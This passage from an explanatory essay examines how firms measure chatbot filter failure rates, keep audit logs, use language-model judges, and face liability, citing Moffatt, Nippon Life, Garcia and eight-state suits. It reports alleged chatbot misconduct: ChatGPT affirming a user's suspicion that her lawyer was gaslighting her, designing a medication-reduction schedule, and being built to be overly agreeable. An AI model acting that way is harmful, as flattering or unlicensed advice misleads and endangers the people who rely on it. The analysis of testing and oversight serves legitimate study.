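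(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 2,000 tests, the bound is about 0.15%. If the bank ran a million conversations like the tests, up to 1,500 failures would be consistent with its perfect score. (The 95% describes the method. A bank that always calculates its bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of cases.)

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million |
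|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in 2,000 tests raises the upper bound on the true failure rate to 0.24%. At the Chinese limit of 100 failures in 1,000 tests, the true rate could be as high as 11.7%.

The tests also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the bank's lawyers wrote 100 drafts and a language model reworded each one 20 times. If the filter always treats all 20 versions alike, the bank has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

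Choosing the best of several results causes a similar problem. Suppose the bank tries 20 filter settings, each with a true failure rate of 0.15%. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one setting gets a perfect score. The bank could report that score truthfully and still mislead the regulator. It should use one set of tests to choose a setting and another to measure that setting's failure rate. An auditor should ask how many settings the bank tried.

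### When users or the system change

The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If group *g* makes up a share *w* of real conversations and the constraint fails in a share *f* of them, the overall failure rate is

Σ *w*_g × *f*_g

Suppose all the tests were single questions, but 10% of real conversations run to many turns, and unlawful advice gets through in 5% of those. The long conversations alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than three times the stated bound. Testing more single questions would lower that bound without detecting these failures. Testing 100 long conversations without a failure would help more, because it would put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for long conversations and 0.3% on their contribution to the overall rate.

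Hostile users are harder to represent, because a random sample of past conversations can't account for how quickly their methods can spread. Someone who finds a wording that defeats the filter will use it again and may post it online, so a one-in-a-million failure could become common within days.

Any change to the system can also invalidate the result. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a system that looks up documents before it answers. When someone rebuilt its document index, the rate of invented facts rose from 4% to 9%, although the model's weights stayed the same. An auditor who checked only the model's version number would have missed the change. The Chinese standard requires companies to have a process for reassessing their systems after important updates, but a rebuilt index would trigger it only if someone recognised the rebuild as important.

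### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act instead requires records of what a system does in use. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

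The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a lending chatbot on a rented model may be both provider and deployer. They must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the documents that financial law already requires.

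Under amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Paul and Nandy's slides still give the original date for high-risk systems, 2 August 2026.

Most of the constraints described so far fall outside these duties. If our bank opened a branch in Dublin, a chatbot that assesses whether customers can repay a loan would be high-risk. One that explains funds probably wouldn't be, even if it gave unlawful advice. Reproducing song lyrics isn't on the list of high-risk uses either.

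Article 12 also sets no failure rate, so a company could log every breach perfectly and comply with it. Other articles require accuracy and robustness at an "appropriate" level, which someone has to turn into a number before a program can check it. Paul and Nandy do this with 43 automated checks, each of which saves evidence filed under the relevant article. For robustness, they set the minimum score for release at

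max(floor, baseline − *δ*)

where *δ* is the largest drop they tolerate. With a floor of 90%, a baseline of 97% and *δ* of 2 points, a new version needs 95%. If the company resets the baseline after every release, the score can slip by two points each time until it reaches the floor, so an auditor should check how the company sets the baseline.

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on an advisory chatbot with 12,000 queries a day and on a content generator. The checks reproduced all 12 findings of a manual expert audit and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. That is a useful saving, but two systems are a small sample, and the slides give no count of false alarms. The comparison also doesn't show whether the checks would catch problems the experts missed.

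### California's independent auditors

Self-assessment is the weak point of both approaches, and California's SB 1119 addresses it for companion chatbots used by children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 along with other child-protection bills. It builds on a 2025 law that requires chatbot companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, remind minors that they are talking to AI, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026).

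The operator assesses the risks to minors and summarises its evaluations of each listed harm. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, an independent auditor then reports on whether the operator has "established and adhered to" policies and practices that comply with the law. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

The threat of perjury should deter an auditor from inventing a result, but it does much less to prevent a weak test. Perjury requires a statement the person knows to be false, so an auditor who asks only 200 questions can honestly certify that none produced a failure. An audit of an operator's policies also doesn't measure how often its system fails. An operator could follow a policy of testing 2,000 questions a month and still have 1,500 failures in a million, a rate that a test of that size can miss.

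According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the attorney general would have until 1 January 2028 to set standards for auditors' independence and eligibility, audit procedures and what the reports must contain. If those standards require auditors to report how many tests they ran, how they chose them and the upper bound on the failure rate, the audits could be more informative than a pass under the Chinese rules.

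Parents may see little of this. According to a summary by GovBuddy (2026), a bill-tracking site, the audit reports stay confidential and the attorney general publishes an annual report on them starting in 2028. Confidentiality is useful because a published list of successful attacks would help people repeat them. But an operator could publish its failure rates without the prompts, and a parent choosing between two chatbots would want to compare those rates.

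An auditor who hopes for more work from the operator isn't fully independent. AB 1405, a bill to create a California register of AI auditors, partly addresses this. According to CalMatters, it bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company in which they have an interest that could impair their objectivity. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom had signed two bills on third-party audits and independent assessments, and that he hopes federal rules will follow them.

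### What a useful record holds

An auditor, however independent, can only check what the company has kept. The record should let her reconstruct a decision and try it again. Suppose the bank's filter blocked the doubtful answer to the customer with the £90,000 pension:

| Part of the record | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source and version | Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, as in force that day; internal guidance, version 4 | To judge the decision by the rule that applied then |
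| System version | Model, system prompt, document index, filter and threshold | To rerun the case and find out which change caused a failure |
| Input | The question, earlier messages and any customer data the filter read | To tell a wrong decision from missing context |
| Decision | Draft answer, score of 0.62, blocked, approved guidance shown instead | To learn what the customer actually saw |
| Later review | A lawyer's verdict, with reasons and date | To count errors and check whether anyone corrected them |

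The record must also cover answers that the filter passed, because a log of blocked answers can show over-blocking but not the prohibited answers that the filter missed.

The tool gate or the filter should write the agent's record, in a store that the agent can't edit. The agent shouldn't write it, just as Rhodes's credit agent shouldn't fill in its own consent field.

To protect the log from the company's own staff, the bank can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does:

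*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is the new entry and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous code. If the bank sends the latest code to an outside party every day, altering or removing an old entry later will make the codes stop matching. The method can't detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that was never recorded.

### Logs and data minimisation

A complete record of a pension conversation contains the customer's age, savings and worries. The GDPR's data minimisation rule applies to such records, and the regulation also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. An auditor would like the bank to keep the whole record, but this may conflict with these rules and with the wishes of the customer, who might prefer that the bank kept nothing.

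The conflict is less severe when the aim is to estimate a failure rate, because a random sample is enough. If the bank has a million conversations a month, it could keep the full text of 10,000 chosen at random until a lawyer or a checked model has reviewed them. If none contains a failure, the upper bound on the share of conversations with a failure is 0.03%. For the other 990,000, the bank could keep only the versions, the score and the decision, because the full text would add little unless it were also reviewed.

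A sample is much less useful when one customer complains, since her conversation probably isn't in it. The bank might keep every conversation for a short fixed period, use them only to handle complaints, and then delete all but the sample. Where the AI Act applies, it would usually have to keep logs for at least six months, though the Act doesn't require every log to contain the full conversation.

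Removing names helps, but if the bank also deletes the customer's age, her plans and her fear of losses from the log, a reviewer can no longer tell whether the answer was a personal recommendation. For her age, replacing "58" with "55 to 60" would usually be enough.

The bank can delete a conversation without breaking the chain of hashes if it stores the conversation separately and puts only its hash in the chain, calculated from the text plus a random number. Once the bank deletes both the text and the number, nobody can recover the text by testing guesses. Logs can also leak secrets. If the payment agent's log records that a message was neutral "because of a suspicious activity report", anyone who can read the log learns of the report, even though that information was withheld from the agent.

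### Language models as auditors

At two minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take a lawyer more than 300 hours to read, so companies will want a model to do most of the reading. The model's mistakes add a second source of error. If it detects only 80% of failures, a clean result on 2,000 tests supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.15%/0.8, or about 0.19%. That increase is modest, but to calculate it the company has to know what share of failures the model detects, and it can only learn that by comparing the model's judgments with those of experts.

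Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Rules*, built a seven-billion-parameter judge model for company statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. The Act requires large companies to describe, for example, how they deal with slavery in their supply chains. The judge takes the expert-written rules for one criterion and another model's reasoning about a sentence, then gives a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy, clarity, faithfulness to the rules and similar qualities.

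The researchers used this score as part of the reward for training a small model, CALLM, to classify sentences. CALLM averaged an F1 score of 0.639 across nine criteria, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4o with a few examples and 0.559 for the same small model trained without the judge. These figures are based on expert labels, so they are fair evidence that the judge's feedback helped in training.

The evidence that the judge agrees with people is much weaker. Five volunteers, two of whom knew the subject, compared 54 pairs of answers from CALLM and GPT-4o. Their overall preference matched the judge's on seven of the nine criteria, which Xu and colleagues call "strong agreement". But the judge had scored CALLM higher on all nine, so a program that always chose CALLM would have matched the volunteers on the same seven. The judge had also helped to train CALLM, so its high scores for that model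 partly reflect the training. An auditor should use a judge that played no part in building the system.

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, October 2026) describes an agent that uses the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to rate texts against 13 legal documents that apply in Canada and Quebec, from the Canadian Charter to a city's privacy policy. The agent classified all 15 test texts correctly, five lawful and ten unlawful. The researchers calculate a 95% interval of 80% to 100% for its accuracy. For the five lawful texts alone, the interval is 57% to 100%, so the agent might wrongly flag two in five lawful texts.

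The texts were also easy to judge. In one, a fictional government threatens cyberattacks unless its neighbour signs a trade agreement within 48 hours. The agent scored every unlawful text 0.05 or less and every lawful one at least 0.90, so the study doesn't show how it handles doubtful cases. The agent may not have needed the law, because it received the same short summary of three passages for every text. A language model wrote the texts and the researchers labelled them without an independent expert, so the study doesn't measure agreement with experts. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge most of this and claim only that the system works as designed.

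For our bank, a better check would start with lawyers labelling a random sample of real answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge catches a share *s* of unlawful answers, wrongly flags a share *f* of lawful ones, and flags a share *q* of all answers, the true share of unlawful answers is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the answers that reached customers, catches 90% of the unlawful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The estimated failure rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. If the judge wrongly flags 2.5% instead, the estimate falls to about 0.6%. An error of half a percentage point in *f* thus changes the reported failure rate by a factor of about two. To estimate *f* that precisely, the lawyers would have to label about 3,000 lawful answers. They would have to do it again whenever the bank changed the judge, and probably after a major change to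 the chatbot too, because the judge may be less accurate on the new model's answers.

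## Who is liable when a constraint fails

A filter can pass an honest audit and still miss an answer that causes a customer to lose her savings. Whether she can recover the money depends on the area of law she sues under. Courts have decided very few such cases, and the best-known ruling concerned an airline ticket and about 650 Canadian dollars.

### The airline chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had said that the reduced bereavement fare could be claimed after travel, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused the discount.

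In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

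Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found the reliance reasonable because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The finding of carelessness matters most for output constraints, but it rested on little evidence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to decide whether a low error rate could amount to reasonable care. The airline also relied on contract terms it failed to produce. A company that supplied this evidence might have done better on both points. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

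The ruling doesn't bind other courts. In an email to colleagues, the law professor Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" and described its analysis as rather superficial (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). But its main point, that a company is responsible for the information it gives customers on its own website, would probably surprise few lawyers anywhere.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

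Moffatt was the airline's customer. The American insurer Nippon Life (2026) is suing OpenAI over conversations in which it took no part.

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit and filed dozens of further motions and requests, one of which cited a non-existent case.

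Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

Illinois has two statutes on unlicensed legal practice. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law, and the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) calls the 1917 Act "the obvious fit", but Nippon Life relied on the Attorney Act.

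In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge and intent that the other two claims require.

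Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is the defendant and responsible for its tool. This seems right, because OpenAI is a legal person even if ChatGPT isn't. Proving intent is harder. To show it, the insurer points to how OpenAI trained the model and alleges that the company knew about the chats through its monitoring systems. That allegation raises the same question about a company's knowledge as the tipping-off offence.

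The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion has been reported since.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

A victim who can't prove intent or carelessness may do better with *strict product liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts have usually applied this rule to physical goods and not to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mushroom guide after readers who trusted the book needed liver transplants.

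Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Florida judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports.

Under the distinction between design and expression, a missing age check and a filter that reads only the latest message are both part of the design, while the harmful sentence itself is expression. A claimant would therefore have to base her claim on the filter, though the sentence may be her best evidence that the filter was defective.

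Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged that Google built the original model and helped integrate it into the app. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true. Conway later refused to let the defendants appeal early, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective. The question of defect may come up again in San Francisco, where a judge ordered in February 2026 that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

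### The eight-state suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, misled consumers about its safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on the development of self-improving models, which an output filter could not impose.

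The suits rely on state consumer protection laws. These let a state compare a company's public claims with how its product behaves, so the state doesn't have to show that any particular answer was unlawful.

OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and added that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). No soft constraint is perfect, but saying so helps defend against a deception claim mainly if the company was equally frank with customers beforehand.

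### One missed answer

Suppose our bank is authorised but has no permission to make personal recommendations. Its filter stops 99% of the drafts that contain them, but misses a draft telling the 58-year-old customer to move her £90,000 pension into the Cautious Fund. She does so, and loses £18,000 when the fund falls by a fifth while her old fund holds steady.

| Route | What she would have to show | What the 99% changes |
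|---|---|---|
| Breach of statute | The bank advised her without permission, which caused her loss | Nothing |
| Negligence | The bank owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her loss | It is evidence of care, but may not be enough |
| Misrepresentation | She reasonably relied on a false statement | Little, because the filter was looking for advice and not for falsehoods |
| Product defect | The chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and caused harm of a kind the law covers | It could help either side, but her loss is purely financial |
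| Consumer protection | The bank misled customers about its service | It depends on what the bank told them |

Breach of statute is her best route. Under section 20 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, an authorised firm that acts outside its permission commits no crime, but a private customer who loses money as a result can generally sue. She doesn't have to prove carelessness. (In practice she would probably start with the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and decides what is fair and reasonable.)

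Misrepresentation fits her case badly, because "you should move your pension" is closer to an opinion than a fact. "The Cautious Fund can't lose money" would be a much better basis for a claim, but an advice filter might let that sentence through as general information. A filter's good score on one legal prohibition is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

Product liability would matter more if she had been injured, for example because a pharmacy's chatbot had told her to double the dose of her tablets. An American court might compare the chatbot with what an ordinary customer would expect, or ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Raine*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, rely on the first test against ChatGPT. Few customers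 would expect a pharmacy to be dangerously wrong even occasionally, so a jury might not excuse a 1% miss rate. The second test is better for the company, which can point out that nobody has built a perfect filter.

Under consumer protection law, the bank's liability depends more on its marketing than on its engineering. If the bank advertised that its chatbot "never gives advice", its own test results prove that the claim was false.

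### How much care is enough

In negligence, the percentage has to be turned into harm and compared with the cost of preventing it. An American judge, Learned Hand, put this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. English courts don't use the formula but weigh much the same factors.

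Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts a million answers a year, 10,000 of them contain forbidden advice, and the filter misses 100 of those. If one in 20 of the missed answers leads a customer to lose money, and the average loss is £10,000, customers lose £50,000 a year. A second check that caught half of the missed answers would save £25,000. The bank is careless not to buy the check if it costs £15,000 a year, including the cost of wrongly blocking lawful answers, but not if it costs £60,000. A bank with a tenth of the traffic could reasonably do without the £15,000 check, even though its filter also stops 99% of forbidden answers, because the check would save only £2,500.

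Even if the bank was careless, our customer must show that a careful bank would, more likely than not, have prevented her loss. The second check would have caught half of the missed drafts, so without further evidence the chance that it would have caught hers is only 50%, and she would lose. The other four customers would lose too, although the bank's carelessness had cost the group about £25,000. She could avoid this result by having an expert run the second check on her draft, if the bank had saved it.

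### Developer, deployer and user

If the bank rents its model from a developer, the customer will normally sue the bank. The bank offered the service and chose the filter's threshold, and *Moffatt* suggests that blaming the software won't help. She has no contract with the developer, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss without one. A physical injury would make a claim against the developer easier, perhaps on the component theory that Conway allowed against Google.

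Whether the bank can then recover the money from the developer depends on their contract. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, and those fees were £6,000, the bank would bear £12,000 of the £18,000 loss even if the model's error caused all of it. Several developers promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, which would be valuable after a ruling like *GEMA v. OpenAI*, but these promises don't usually extend to bad advice. Neither a cap nor such a promise reduces what the bank's customer can claim from the bank.

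New York's S7263 would put all the liability on the deployer when a company licenses someone else's model, which would make it easy for victims to know whom to sue. But the deployer often can't retrain the model or even inspect it, and the developer can't know that a particular bank lacks permission to advise. A sensible division would make the deployer pay for failures that depend on its own legal position or settings, and the developer pay for faults that recur across many deployers. Someone other than the customer should have to find out which kind of failure occurred.

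OpenAI argues that misuse of ChatGPT is its users' responsibility, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). This argument is somewhat persuasive when a user deliberately defeats a filter, and courts can reduce damages for a claimant's own fault. But our pension customer only asked the bank's chatbot about the bank's funds.

Terms of service can't settle who is liable either. According to Nippon Life's complaint, OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Such terms may help OpenAI against a user who accepted them, but Nippon Life never did. They also don't stop the model from drafting a motion, because they restrict what the user may do, not what the model can output. In Britain, a company can't use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its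 negligence, and its other exclusions must be fair.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

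AB 316 would rule out an argument like Air Canada's, but it doesn't make anyone liable. A Californian bank could still argue that it took reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The second argument would be hard to make if the bank had a test report predicting 100 failures a year.

In the *Nippon Life* case, OpenAI makes the slightly different argument that ChatGPT can't have intentions at all, rather than that it acted alone. AB 316 doesn't govern the insurer's claims, which are under Illinois law. It is more likely to matter in a suit filed in California in October 2026 by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. OpenAI couldn't defend itself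 by arguing that ChatGPT had acted autonomously, but it could dispute that the schedule caused her death.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them, so the parties may dispute which rules apply to a chatbot that changes every month.

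The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer of the bank's Dublin branch couldn't use it to recover her £18,000. It also doesn't cover a breach of privacy or discrimination by itself. Most prohibitions that companies turn into output constraints therefore fall outside it. The main exceptions are rules against dangerous medical answers and encouragement of self-harm.

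Even there, a company might argue that a wrong dose is information rather than a product defect, since the directive's preamble excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. With a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, the software itself produces the error, so treating the error as a software defect seems the better reading, but no court has yet tested it under the new rules.

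Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the victim has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. The patient with the wrong dose might produce a screenshot and her medical records, then ask for the filter's test results and the log of her conversation.

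If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

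Suppose the company does disclose its results, and they show that the filter stops 99% of dangerous answers. The court would decide whether the filter provides the safety people are entitled to expect, considering its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. This could be a problem for a supplier that sells a safety filter as a separate product, because every dangerous answer the filter misses is such a failure.

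Companies can't contract out of the directive. A deployer that markets a rented model under its own name can count as a manufacturer, and if the deployer and the developer are both liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

### Whether good testing should protect a company

Some legislators have proposed a *safe harbour*, under which a company that meets a testing standard avoids some or all liability. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. A narrow version is in force in Texas, where a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through testing has a defence. It applies only against the attorney general, since the law doesn't let individuals sue.

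Supporters of a safe harbour argue that companies will test more if testing protects them from liability, and that nobody can plan around unlimited liability for a system that is bound to fail sometimes. Critics object that a safe harbour leaves victims to bear the remaining harm. At our bank, five customers a year would lose £10,000 each on average. If the bank had to compensate them all, it would pay £50,000 a year, or 5p per answer. It could cover this by raising its charges or buying insurance, but a customer who has just lost part of her pension can't do either.

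A safe harbour also gives the bank no legal reason to exceed the standard. If the standard is 99%, raising the filter to 99.5% saves the bank nothing, whereas a bank that pays for every loss would save £25,000 a year.

As critics of the original S7263 feared, companies that had to pay for every loss would tend to block too much, and a small legal charity might close its chatbot. These concerns are serious, but insurance or a cap on liability for small non-profit providers would address the charity's problem better than a general exemption.

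The case for rewarding good tests is strongest when deciding punishment. A company that tested honestly and fixed what it found doesn't deserve $10 million in punitive damages or a prosecution, but its customer's loss is the same whether or not it tested. British financial law already separates punishment from compensation in roughly this way. An unauthorised firm can defend itself against prosecution by proving due diligence, while a customer's right to compensation under section 20 doesn't depend on the firm's fault.

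### What a known failure rate proves

Without such protection, a company's lawyers may worry that a test report will help the other side. The bank would present its 99% as proof of care, but the customer's lawyer would use the same figure to argue that the bank knew 100 unlawful answers a year were reaching customers and left the chatbot running.

Past cases support this worry. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger and that fixes were cheap. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. In *Garcia*, Conway held that Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that Google knew the chatbot was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge couldn't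 at that stage consider what Google had done afterwards to correct the problems.

Nippon Life similarly uses OpenAI's change of terms to argue that OpenAI had long known people used ChatGPT for legal help, and that its failure to forbid this sooner shows complicity. American rules of evidence may limit this argument, because they generally bar a claimant from using a precaution taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. Otherwise, companies would be afraid to make improvements. The rule doesn't cover a test report written before the injury.

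The report's weight as evidence should depend on how much the bank had learned about the failures. If the missed answers have no obvious pattern, the bank knows only that some will get through, as a hospital knows that some operations will go wrong. If the report shows that the filter misses 5% of forbidden answers in long conversations and almost none elsewhere, the bank knows where the defect is. Leaving it in place for a year would then look much worse than the filter's overall 99% success rate suggests. The bank's best evidence of care would be a dated record showing that it found the pattern in March and fixed it in April, or explaining why it couldn't.

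In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it couldn't have known what a user was planning. It denies having had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Statistics about past conversations wouldn't show that OpenAI knew of this user's plan, but they could show that it should have expected some users to plan violence, which might be relevant to negligence.

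A bank gains little by choosing not to test. Ignorance could help it against claims that require actual knowledge, and perhaps against punitive damages. But in negligence a court considers what the bank should have known, and 100 unlawful answers a year are easy to find. The EU directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale, but it doesn't depend on what the company chose to look for. Under section 20 the bank's knowledge makes no difference, and an untested filter would probably leave it with more customers to compensate.
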